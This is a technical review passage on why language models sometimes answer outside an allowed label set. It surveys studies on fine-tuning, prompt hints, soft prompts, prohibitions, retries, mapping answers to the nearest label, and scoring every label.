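*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes format specialization as a quick, early form of forgetting that may leave a model's deeper knowledge intact. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea directly by training small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuning them on sequences that used only half of its rules. At first the models used the missing rules about half the time when writing, but this soon fell to near zero, although nothing in the training explicitly penalized them for it.

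The models could still interpret the missing rules when reading, and they lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on English and French behaved similarly. It largely stopped writing French within 100 steps of English-only fine-tuning, but recovered at once if French text returned soon enough. In larger models that write code, Luo and colleagues found the same pattern only in some cases.

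Fine-tuning can suppress a kind of answer without removing the model's knowledge of it. This suggests that a fine-tuned classifier can still produce the words it would have used before fine-tuning, though with low probability.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found a similar gap between recent models' knowledge and their written answers. They fine-tuned three models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters each on short answers to factual questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the share of answers the parser could not read rose from 6% to 45%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test they scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

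The training data had no fixed label set, but its answers averaged only about 30 tokens, and the models learned to give short answers to everything. One prompt asked for a letter urging a friend to vote, written entirely in lowercase. The fine-tuned model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, an extra loss term keeps the new model's token probabilities close to the original's on those answers. This reduced the average decline on five general benchmarks from 28.1 to 2.4 points. In a simpler version that trained directly on saved answers, the decline was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with answers from the instruction data set.

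Fine-tuning can also make models stop writing out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, which both normally do this, on chemistry questions whose answers came without reasoning. The share of chemistry outputs with valid reasoning fell to 0% while accuracy kept rising, to between 50 and 57%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. On a separate mathematics test, Qwen3 still gave valid reasoning in 60% of its outputs under its default format, and Nemotron did so in nearly all of its outputs.

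### Valid answers from one example per task

A model that trains on many label sets learns a more general habit of answering with one of the labels in the prompt. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) examines how much of the benefit of instruction tuning comes from this habit alone. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each with a written description. Kung and Peng trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 unseen tasks.

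Before training, 27% of the model's answers on the classification tasks were in the label set. After training on one example per task, 97% were, and accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%. Learning to answer within the label set could explain almost all of this gain, since random guessing among the allowed labels scores 42.6%. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%.

Dividing accuracy by the share of valid answers shows that the untrained model was right in about 47% of its valid answers, and the model trained on one example per task in about 44%. This small drop means little, because the untrained model's valid answers may have come from easier tasks. On these figures, the first example of each task taught the model to give valid answers but nothing measurable about which answer was right. The trained model's score matched guessing overall, but it could have done better than chance on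 some tasks and worse on others.

Kung and Peng also changed the training material to see what the model was using. They cut the task descriptions to a bare list of labels, such as "Label: 1. Label: 2.", and classification accuracy stayed almost the same. In a separate experiment, they replaced the solved examples in the prompts with incorrectly solved ones in the right format. With up to 50 training examples per task, the overall score barely changed.

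The finding about bare label lists also held for the larger LLaMA-7B, which reached 59.2% with full descriptions and 56.6% with the lists. Both are well above the guessing score, so this model had learned more than the format.

Invalid answers can even reverse a comparison between models. Kung and Peng tested two T5 descendants, T0 and Tk-Instruct, with and without constrained decoding:

| Model | Valid answers | Accuracy | Accuracy with constrained decoding |
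|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 64.6% | 34.0% | 51.3% |
| Tk-Instruct (770M) | 96.2% | 44.3% | 47.1% |
| Random guessing among the labels | 100% | 42.7% | – |

T0 scores below the guessing baseline without the constraint, but above both that baseline and Tk-Instruct with it. If the constraint changed only the invalid answers, the constrained T0 was right on about 49% of the items it had previously answered outside the label set, and on 53% of the others. T0 therefore seems able to classify the first group nearly as well as the second.

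T0 answered outside the label set far more often in Kung and Peng's tests than the roughly 2% of the time that Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues reported, probably because of the prompts. Kung and Peng used tasks and descriptions from Natural Instructions, the collection Tk-Instruct was trained on, while T0 was trained on 39 tasks with prompts in a different style.

### Label names and the amount of data

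One example per task was enough to make 97% of answers valid on unseen tasks, but more data does not reliably remove the last failures. eBay's models still invented tags after training on about 135,000 messages. The wording of the labels does matter less for accuracy as training data grows. In *Label Representations in Modeling Classification as Text Generation*, Chen, Xu and Wang (2020) trained T5 on four classification tasks with labels that ranged from the usual names to random strings. Names related to the task worked best on some tasks when there was little data, but the choice of names did not affect overall performance with the full data sets.

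Research on search engines supports this. *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (2020) trained T5 to write "true" for a relevant document and "false" for an irrelevant one. Swapping the two words lowered the ranking score at all three training sizes tested (in one case from 0.261 to 0.235), though with the least data the difference was within the noise. The paper's explanation is that T5 can rely on what it learned about the words in pretraining when fine-tuning data is scarce. *RankT5* (2022), which used the large MS MARCO data set, found no meaningful difference between "true" and a meaningless placeholder token.

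These three studies offer only indirect evidence about validity, because none focuses on how often a model leaves its label set. They do suggest that a developer with plenty of data could replace long topic names with short codes while losing little accuracy. A one-token code gives the model fewer chances to go wrong than a three-token name, and it has no parts for the model to recombine. For rare topics, though, losing a meaningful name might hurt accuracy.

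### Unfamiliar inputs

Training lowers the probability of stray tokens on the training inputs, and other inputs benefit only as far as the model generalizes. One user of the OpenAI forum posted token probabilities that show how abruptly this can fail. In the thread *Fine-tuned GPT-3 binary classification model label prompt with a random token*, from July 2023, the user had fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model to label documents "simple" or "normal". Converted from logarithms, the probabilities for four documents are:

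| Input length (tokens) | "simple" | "normal" | Blank token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,040 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1,077 | 0.81 | 0.17 | below 0.01 |
| 1,156 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 1,252 | 0.04 | below 0.04 | 0.54 |

The label mass is at least 0.91 for the first three documents and at most 0.07 for the last. A blank token ranks first there, so greedy decoding fails every time. The user solved the problem by limiting inputs to 512 tokens and reported changing nothing else. This suggests that length is the cause, perhaps because few training documents were so long, but a few documents from one user are not enough to confirm it. The label mass also does not fall steadily with length, since it is higher at 1,156 tokens than at 1,040.

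This may explain why Raffel and colleagues never saw T5 write a stray label, though they did not investigate why, so any explanation is an inference. Besides the long training on a few fixed labels, it probably helped that "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" share no obvious parts that could recombine, and that the test inputs resembled the training inputs. Greedy decoding would also have hidden any small probability left on other tokens, so sampling from the same models might have produced a few stray labels.

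## Why prompts shift probabilities but forbid nothing

Fine-tuning takes labeled examples and computing time, so developers often start by asking the model to use only the allowed labels. A *text hint* is a restriction written in the prompt, such as "answer only yes or no". Text hints usually work when there are few labels. When Yu and colleagues asked models for one of four labels ("no", "low", "medium" or "high"), their parser found a valid label in 98.49% of the outputs.

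A hint acts on the scores that enter the softmax. In most language models, the score of a token $v$ is the product of two vectors:

$$s(v) = w_v \cdot h(\text{hint}, x)$$

The vector $w_v$ belongs to the token and stays fixed after training. The model computes the vector $h$ from all the text so far, including the hint. Adding a hint changes $h$, which can raise the scores of the allowed labels and lower all the others. But no wording can forbid a token, because that would take a score of minus infinity and both vectors contain only finite numbers.

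A toy case shows how much a hint can achieve within this limit. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, one of them is the only allowed label, and the other 31,999 all have the same score. If the label's score is higher than theirs by $d$, then at temperature 1

$$P(\text{off-label}) = \frac{31{,}999}{e^{d} + 31{,}999}$$

| Lead of the label, $d$ | Probability of an off-label token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% |
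| 10 | 59% |
| 15 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.007% |
| 30 | 0.0000003% |

A logit lead of 10 over every other token makes the label about 22,000 times as likely as any one of them, but there are nearly 32,000 other tokens, so together they still get most of the probability. A hint in the prompt that adds another 10 to the lead cuts the off-label share to about one in 15,000. At eBay's load of 250 messages a second, sampling would still produce some 1,400 off-label answers a day.

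In this toy case, greedy decoding would write the label every time, even with a lead of 10, because every other token is far less likely. Real models spread probability less evenly over the other tokens, and one strong alternative such as "-issue" is enough to make greedy decoding fail.

### Listing the labels

The most direct hint is the label set itself. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) created FLAN by fine-tuning a Google model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 data sets phrased as instructions. They appended the word "OPTIONS" and a list of the possible answers to each classification task. They reasoned that other ways of saying yes can take probability away from the word "yes", and the list shows the model which wording counts.

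Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, measured how much a label list helps. They used Natural Instructions, a collection of tasks with written definitions that Kung and Peng also used. They sorted the content of each definition into eight kinds, such as the label list, the meaning of each label and the description of the input. Then they retrained two models, T5 and BART, with one or more kinds removed from all the definitions. They scored the results with Rouge-L, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100 and is close to accuracy when the answers are short labels.

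| Removed from the definitions | Change on label sets seen in training | Change on new label sets |
|---|---|---|
| List of labels | +0.1 | −15.9 |
| Meaning of each label | −13.2 | −6.1 |

The label list made no difference when the model had already trained on the same labels, which fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model its label set. On new label sets, removing the list lowered performance by 15.9 points, even though every prompt still contained two solved examples. Two examples can show at most two labels, so they are a poor substitute for a longer list.

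The meanings of the labels mattered most when the labels were familiar. Yin and colleagues suggest that a name such as "yes" stands for different things in different tasks, and that the definition shows which meaning applies. Without the definition, a model could choose a valid label based on the wrong meaning.

Most other details mattered little, at least for the smaller models. When Yin and colleagues removed every description of the input, the classification score of the 770-million-parameter T5 rose from 60.2 to 64.7. The score of the 3-billion-parameter T5 fell from 70.8 to 64.9, so it made more use of those descriptions. But even that model scored 73.4, slightly above its original 70.8, when given only the type of task, the subject area and the labels.

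The larger T5 scored 64.1 when the words of each definition were in random order, compared with 55.6 when it had no definition. This is consistent with part of a hint's effect coming simply from having the right words in the prompt. In many cases, the models also managed with only part of the label list, presumably because they could guess the rest.

### Synonyms compete for probability

Rouge-L, like accuracy, does not distinguish off-label answers from valid but wrong ones, but Wiegreffe and colleagues measured label mass directly. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from three data sets in three formats: the question alone, the question followed by the choices in a sentence, and the question followed by a lettered list, to be answered with a letter. Each prompt also included zero to eight solved examples.

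When the prompt contained only the question, the allowed labels together received very little probability, because the prompt didn't include the list's wording and much of the probability could go to other wordings.

To separate the effect of the choices from that of the question, Wiegreffe and colleagues also showed the models the choices alone. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, this raised the average label mass from 0 to 67%, while accuracy stayed near chance. Adding the question raised label mass by only 3 more points but accuracy by 12. The choices therefore mainly determined which strings got probability, and the question determined which of them got the most.

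Adding a single solved example moved much of the remaining probability onto the allowed labels. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice everyday questions, the lettered list alone gave OPT 30B, an open model from Meta, a label mass of 75%. One example raised it to 97%. FLAN-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions, was already above 99% without an example.

Higher label mass did not always bring higher accuracy. These are the CommonsenseQA results with one solved example:

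| Model | Label mass, question only | Accuracy, question only | Label mass, lettered list | Accuracy, lettered list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 1.6% | 57.4% | 97.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 curie | 1.7% | 52.4% | 98.7% | 19.6% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.6% | 63.5% | 98.5% | 48.3% |
| FLAN-T5 (11B) | 9.5% | 69.0% | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.6% | 71.4% | 99.95% | 79.4% |

All the accuracy figures come from label scoring. A program computed the model's probability for each allowed answer and took the highest, so every prediction was valid. But when the prompt made OPT almost certain to write an allowed letter, its accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing.

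The first three models were trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, and Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that, of the three formats, a bare question is closest to that training. The lettered list also requires a model to match each letter to its answer, which OPT apparently could not do. But letters were only part of the problem, because when the choices appeared in a sentence and OPT answered in full words, its label mass was 76% and its accuracy was still only 35%.

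The last two models were further trained on instructions, and they benefited from the list. (FLAN-T5 had also trained on CommonsenseQA, which inflates its score.) Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend showing the choices to instruction-trained models and omitting them for models without that training. Nearly all chat models today have had instruction training, so the recommendation for them is to show the list.

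### When the missing probability can change the answer

Low label mass does not necessarily spoil label scoring. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a simple test. Let $\hat{y}$ be the label with the highest probability and $y_2$ the runner-up. Competition from synonyms cannot have changed the prediction if

$$1 - \text{label mass} < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

In the example of the whirlpool bath (0.55) and the puddle (0.35), the two choices add up to 0.9, leaving 0.1 for all other answers. Even if all of that 0.1 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that choice would only reach 0.45 and still lose.

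If the probabilities were 0.45 and 0.38 instead, 0.17 would be missing and the gap would be only 0.07, so synonyms could change the result. They might not, though, because the missing probability could belong to "bathtub", which supports the winner, or to words unrelated to either choice.

With the question alone and one example, OPT passed the test on none of the 500 CommonsenseQA questions. With the lettered list, it passed on only 55%, despite a label mass of 97%. On the other 45%, the gap between the top two letters must have been no larger than the small probability missing from the labels. This fits OPT's accuracy, since a model that cannot use the letters would give them all similar probabilities. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 passed on more than 99% of the questions.

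The test applies only to label scoring. Under free sampling, the missing 0.1 is still the probability of an off-label answer, however large the gap is.

### Soft prompts

A text hint is limited to words in the model's vocabulary, while a soft prompt consists of vectors that training can set to any values. If any prompt could force a model to stay within its label set, a soft prompt should be the most likely to do so, because training can tune it on thousands of labeled examples.

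In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors for a frozen T5 model, using the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning. With the largest T5, at 11 billion parameters, this matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks.

Lester and colleagues started some of the prompt's vectors at those of the label words, such as "true" and "false", expecting this to prime the model to keep to the allowed labels. After training, these vectors were often still close to the label words. Prompts that started from random values also tended to move toward the label words, so training seems to put a kind of label list into the prompt even without that starting point.

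That was not enough for one version of T5. It had been trained only to fill gaps in text where numbered markers replaced some of the words, by writing out each marker followed by the missing words. On many SuperGLUE tasks, the three middle sizes (roughly 250 million to 3 billion parameters) never learned to produce a legal label and scored 0%. They mostly copied part of the input or wrote nothing. The results barely varied across three runs, so an unlucky start does not explain them.

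Lester and colleagues had predicted trouble because every answer in this model's training began with a marker. Fine-tuning easily corrects this by changing the weights that give the marker its high score. Prompt tuning leaves those weights unchanged, so training can only search for a soft prompt that makes the frozen model score "true" above a marker, and it may never find one.

But the marker cannot be the whole problem. Lester and colleagues also tried starting every target answer with a marker, so that the model could begin in its usual way, and this helped very little. The model had also never read text without gaps or written an ordinary answer, and a soft prompt apparently could not make up for that either.

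Further pre-training did solve the problem. Lester and colleagues trained the models to continue ordinary text, using up to 100,000 more steps, a tenth of the original number. This changed the weights so that the models produced ordinary words by default, and the soft prompt only had to influence which ones the model chose. Soft prompts then worked reliably at all five model sizes.

The 11-billion-parameter model did well even without the extra training. It also needed less steering in general. It performed well with a single prompt vector, and starting the vectors from label words rather than random values made no difference. The experiments do not establish why, but a larger model may have more ways for its input to change its output. Size cannot fully explain the results, because the smallest model also did better than the three in the middle.

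Later work found that the extra pre-training does not fully solve the problem. In *SuperPos-Prompt*, SadraeiJavaeri, McHardy and colleagues (2024) trained soft prompts of ten vectors for the two smallest adapted models on 13 tasks, and gave a score of zero wherever the model did not settle on valid labels. With ordinary soft prompts, this happened on three to five tasks, depending on the model and on whether they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the entailment task MNLI, the larger model scored zero without dropout and got about a third of the answers right with it, which is the level of guessing.

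Their own method, which builds each prompt vector as a weighted sum of 128 word vectors, produced no such zeros with the same frozen models. So the models could already write valid labels, but ordinary training had failed to find a prompt that made them do it.

### How well recent models obey

People often prompt current models for much more than a label. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Verma told the models to answer only in JSON, a standard text format for data, and gave them a schema, which specifies the fields an answer must have and the values each can take. Some fields, such as an entity's type, allowed only values from a fixed list.

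A program rejected 1,126 of the 3,997 attempts, but a value from outside a fixed list was the main fault in only eight, or 0.2% of all attempts. Four of those eight came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recent models thus follow a label list in the prompt very well, though not perfectly.

The models were much worse at following other restrictions. Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence, a line of three backticks, around its JSON in all 475 of its first attempts, and 66.1% of its attempts failed overall. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest failure rate, 3.5%. Yet Haiku 4.5 gave a valid label 100% of the time when Yu and colleagues asked it to judge responsibility. This may be partly because Yu and colleagues' parser extracted the label from the model's text, while Verma's rejected anything except bare JSON.

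Verma also tried stronger hints on Haiku 4.5. The model used a code fence in 49% of attempts with the standard prompt, 34% with a more forceful instruction and 25% with solved examples. The groups of questions were not matched, so the exact differences are uncertain, but fences remained common under every prompt.

Some of the failures resemble eBay's "shipping-issue". One rule required every identifier to start with a lower-case letter, but for an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue", which is sensible but starts with a digit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 similarly exceeded length limits, for example by writing notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250.

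Models also follow each restriction less often as more are added. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models for short texts under 1 to 12 restrictions, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. With one restriction, the models obeyed it 71% of the time. With eight, they obeyed each one about 41% of the time and all eight together only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but its success rate fell below half at seven restrictions. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three or fewer.

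Vasileva finds that the failures are nearly independent, so the chances multiply. Multiplying the averages does not give 5.7%, since 0.41 to the eighth power is less than 0.1%. The higher figure probably comes from a few strong models that satisfied all eight fairly often.

Most of these restrictions are harder to follow than a label list, because the model has to keep track of a word count or a banned letter through the whole text, while choosing a label is close to a single decision. When Vasileva added more restrictions, models still followed the single-decision ones, such as including a certain word, almost as well as before. Even so, small failure rates compound in a classification prompt with many rules. If a model obeys each of eight rules 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it obeys all eight only 92% of the time.

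### Telling a model what not to write

Many prompts also contain prohibitions, such as "do not explain your answer" or "do not invent new topics". Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied the simplest kind, a ban on one word. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2,500 questions with one obvious one-word answer each, such as "What is the capital of France?" For each question, Rana measured how likely the model was to give that answer, then added an instruction not to use the word and sampled 16 answers.

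The model gave the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's probability before the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher. Greedy decoding was no safer, giving the forbidden word on 438 of the 903 questions in the high-probability group.

Within that group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average where greedy decoding obeyed it, and by only 0.19 where it did not. A word that starts at 0.95 and loses 0.19 still has 0.76, so it easily stays in first place. (Part of this difference follows from the way Rana sorted the cases, because a word must keep a high probability to appear under greedy decoding.)

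In 27% of the failures, the ban raised the probability of the forbidden word, most often when the word had been unlikely at first. A prompt has to mention a word to ban it, and the mention alone can make the word more likely. Rana also found an increase in 13% of the successes, so an increase does not always lead to failure. Most failures happened because the ban lowered the probability too little.

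These results come from one small model, but *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found a similar pattern. Models complied more than 99% of the time with restrictions that matched their usual way of writing code, and about 9 percentage points less often with restrictions that went against it. "Use X" also appeared easier to follow than "do not use Y", perhaps because the second requires the model to suppress something it was about to write.

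This could also explain Qwen2's trouble with film reviews when "neutral" was not on the list, since omitting a word the model tends to use works like banning it. If so, developers would do better to choose labels the model already tends to use than to add warnings against labels outside the list.

Reasoning before the answer can make a prohibition much more effective. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain related words. They compared a written ban with a block on the tokens of the forbidden words:

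| Model | No ban | Written ban | Tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | – | 97.4% | 92.3% |

The figures are the shares of descriptions that followed the rules. For gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, the written ban did better than the block. The block kept out the words on its list, but the list did not include the word to be guessed, and almost all the failures under the block were descriptions that used that word.

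### The best case for prompting

Most of these studies used prompts written by hand. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*When Correct Isn't Usable*, 2026) used a model to improve the prompt instead. Their tool, AloLab, runs the target model on 150 arithmetic problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrites the instructions based on the successes and failures. After three rewrites, the tool keeps the version that does best on a separate set of problems. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or token probabilities, so it also works with models available only through a company's interface.

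The target models had to answer in JSON with two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the number. Galeone and colleagues counted an answer as usable only if it was both correct and in the right format. On 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the shares of usable answers were:

| Model | Short hand-written prompt | Constrained decoding | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
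| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 52.5% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 15.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 32.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | not tested | 95.2% |

Constrained decoding enforced valid JSON but could not ensure that the numbers were correct. Under the constraint, more than half of Gemma's outputs were exact duplicates of one another. Constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as an ordinary run without instructions, while the optimized prompts took about as long as the ordinary run or less. Optimizing the prompts takes thousands of calls to the target model but is done only once.

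This is a strong result for a developer who cares about the number of usable answers, and guaranteed valid JSON is of little use if the answers inside are wrong. But the comparison favors the optimized prompts, which explained the format at length, while the models under constrained decoding got no written instructions about it. The hand-written prompt was also a weak baseline for GPT-4o and Gemma, which scored zero only because they put their answers in code fences. GPT-4o got 95.7% of the answers right inside those fences, so a script that removed them would have done as well as the optimized prompt.

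The optimized prompts were not always reliable either. On MATH, a harder set of problems, two of Qwen's five runs ended with almost no usable answers because the model wrote an extra backslash that the parser did not recognize. With the weaker Claude 3 Haiku as the optimizer, Llama's average on GSM8K fell to 61%, and results varied widely between runs.

The task also differs from classification, since a number in a JSON field is not a choice from a label set. The tool is the researchers' own. They did not test an optimized prompt together with constrained decoding, although a developer could use both.

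## Repairing the answer, scoring every label, or adding a classification head

Even a well-prompted or fine-tuned model occasionally writes an answer outside the allowed labels, so the software using its answers needs a rule for those cases. One option is to repair the answer. Another is to stop the model from writing freely, either by comparing the probabilities of the allowed labels or by changing the output layer.

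### Asking again

The simplest repair is to run the model again. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, Bucher and Martini (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to sort news articles, tweets and political texts into two or three classes. They instructed the models to answer with one of the given labels and nothing else, and set the temperature to 0.1. The models still sometimes wrote something else, so the researchers repeated the prompt until the output matched a label.

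If such a loop ends, the answer is valid. At temperature 1, the loop also preserves the labels' relative probabilities, because it returns each label with its original probability divided by the label mass. In the invented shipping example, where the label mass was 0.74, it would return "refund-status" 0.38 / 0.74 = 51% of the time.

If 2% of answers are invalid and the tries are independent, three tries in a row all fail with probability $0.02^3 = 0.000008$, or 0.0008%. At eBay's load of 250 messages a second, that would leave about 170 messages a day without a valid tag, compared with 432,000 with a single try.

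But the tries are usually not independent. Greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt (apart from tiny numerical differences), so the second and third tries fail whenever the first does, and the failure rate stays at 2%. A low temperature is not much better. In the shipping example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 gives the leading token most of the probability at each step. This raises the share of invalid answers from 26% to 77%, so all three tries fail 46% of the time.

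Sampling at temperature 1 does not fully solve this, because the 2% is an average over messages. If $q(x)$ is the chance of an invalid answer to message $x$, the share of messages still without a label after three tries is the average of $q(x)^3$, which depends on how the failures cluster:

| How the 2% arises | Still invalid after three tries |
|---|---|
| Every message fails 2% of the time | 0.0008% |
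| 4% of messages fail half the time, the rest never | 0.5% |
| 2% of messages always fail, the rest never | 2% |

The OpenAI forum user's fine-tuned GPT-3 model was close to the last row, since it lost nearly all of its label mass on one of the four documents. For that document, three samples would all fail at least 80% of the time, and a valid answer would take 14 or more tries on average. A retry loop therefore needs a limit and a plan for inputs that reach it. Changing something between tries, such as the prompt's wording, should help more than repeating the same request.

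Retrying also doesn't check whether the final valid answer is correct. When Bucher and Martini asked models to label German political texts "Angry" or "Non-Angry", GPT-4 agreed with the human label 20% of the time and Claude 15%, while always answering "Non-Angry" would have scored 71%. Because there were only two labels, reversing Claude's answers would have scored 85%. A mix-up between the label names and the codes 0 and 1 therefore seems at least as likely as an inability to recognize anger, although Bucher and Martini conclude that prompted models struggle with specialized tasks.

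### Mapping to the nearest label, or discarding

Software can also replace an invalid answer with the closest allowed label. Sometimes the answer already contains the label, along with other text. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, searched each reply for the allowed labels, starting with the longest, so that "very positive" would not count as "positive".

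If the reply contains no label, the software has to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software embeds the reply and picks the label whose vector is most similar. This takes little compute because the label vectors need computing only once. A multilingual embedding model could probably have matched GPT-4o's Polish ratings to the allowed labels.

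Matching always returns a valid label, even when the model's answer gives no basis for choosing one. A truncated reply such as "Understood. I will" still has a nearest label, but that label is meaningless. Requiring a minimum similarity would screen out such cases but leave some messages without a label. The matching step also compares the labels only with the written answer, not with the original message, so every "shipping-issue" gets the same replacement, whether the buyer was complaining about the cost or the delay.

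*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) compared this method with label scoring on eight classification tasks. The prompts contained five solved examples but no list of labels, so the model often had to guess what a label was called. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average macro-F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 53.4 with mapping and 54.2 with plain label scoring.

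The averages hide large differences between datasets. Mapping did better on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 labels (47.5 against 37.8), and much worse on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries by type (67.3 against 83.4). Mapping had better examples, because its prompts used the solved cases most similar to the input, while label scoring used random ones.

Discarding invalid answers works well when the model gives several answers for each input. In one experiment, Cook and Song drew ten samples per input and took the most common label. If two samples were invalid, they calculated the shares from the other eight. But if the software discards the only answer, the message has no label, and a person or a default rule has to supply one. The remaining labels are all valid, but they probably belong to the easier messages.

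### Scoring every label

Label scoring, the method behind Wiegreffe and colleagues' accuracy figures, avoids stray answers by never asking the model to write one. As a formula, the prediction is:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L} \sum_{t=1}^{T_\ell} \log p(\ell_t \mid x, \ell_1, \dots, \ell_{t-1})$$

Here $T_\ell$ is the number of tokens in label $\ell$. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities and avoids extremely small numbers. In the shipping example, label scoring selects "refund-status", while greedy decoding produces "shipping-issue".

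Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, used label scoring because their fine-tuned generative models could predict words outside the label set. Their results also show that a valid label may still be wrong. On SNLI, an entailment task with three labels, a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on a tenth of the data gave only valid answers but reached an F1 of only 0.39, compared with 0.84 for BERT.

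Running the model once per label to score the labels is slow because each run processes the prompt again. Suppose a prompt has 500 tokens and there are 112 labels of four tokens each. Separate runs would process 112 × 504 = 56,448 tokens. If the program stores the model's intermediate results for the prompt and reuses them, the model processes 500 + 448 = 948 tokens, and it can process the labels in parallel.

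In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) also shorten the labels. They number the options in the prompt and start the model's reply with "Best answer: [", so that each label becomes a number and a closing bracket, such as "12]". The closing bracket prevents double counting, because "1" alone is also the beginning of "12". With more than 150 options, this method takes one pass over the prompt and at most three short steps. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model without extra training got 69.0% of Banking77 right with this method and 68.5% when it wrote the number itself.

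Showing the model all the options at once helps. On 231 public test items from JevBench, a benchmark for choosing among given options, a system that scored each option in a separate prompt got 76.2% right, while Li and Wagle's method got 81.4% with the same model. They point out that some questions require comparing the options, for example when one is "none of the above". Label scoring can also be combined with reasoning. When the model first wrote out its reasoning, up to a token limit, and the program then scored the options, accuracy rose to 94.8%.

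The main practical obstacle to label scoring is that it needs the model's token probabilities, which many companies do not provide in full. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that OpenAI's interface, for example, gives them only for the 20 most probable tokens at each step. In a task with 77 or 112 labels, many labels would therefore have no score.

### Long labels and common phrases

Label scoring tends to favor short names, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The highest-scoring label is therefore not always the best one. Given no examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often when sorting questions from Yahoo by topic.

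A common correction averages over the tokens by taking the $T_\ell$-th root of the label's probability, but this can favor long labels with predictable endings. If "Sports" has a probability of 0.10 and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.98, their product is 0.044, so "Sports" wins without the correction. With the correction, "Business & Finance" wins because the cube root of 0.044 is 0.35, even though the model gave "Business" a probability of only 0.05. Llama did over-predict "Business & Finance" after this correction.

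Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different correction, mainly because other wordings of the same answer take probability away from the listed one. They divide the label's probability by the probability it has without the specific input:

$$\text{score}(\ell) = \frac{P(\ell \mid x)}{P(\ell \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

The text $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral prompt that only indicates what kind of answer should follow. In one of their examples, the model has to complete "The bar closed because" with either "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave the first answer a higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The neutral prompt here is just the word "because". These invented numbers show how the division changes the winner:

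| Answer | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | 300 in a billion | 150 in a billion | 2 |
| it was 3 AM | 100 in a billion | 5 in a billion | 20 |

Mentioning the bar only doubles the probability of the answer about the crowd, because a crowd can explain many things. It makes the answer about the hour 20 times as likely, since the hour is a rare explanation in general.

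The division also reduces the effect of wording. When Holtzman and colleagues changed "3 AM" to "3:30AM", the answer's log probability fell from about −16 to about −20. This made the answer roughly 55 times less probable, though its meaning was nearly the same. The corrected score was still higher for the new wording than for "it was crowded".

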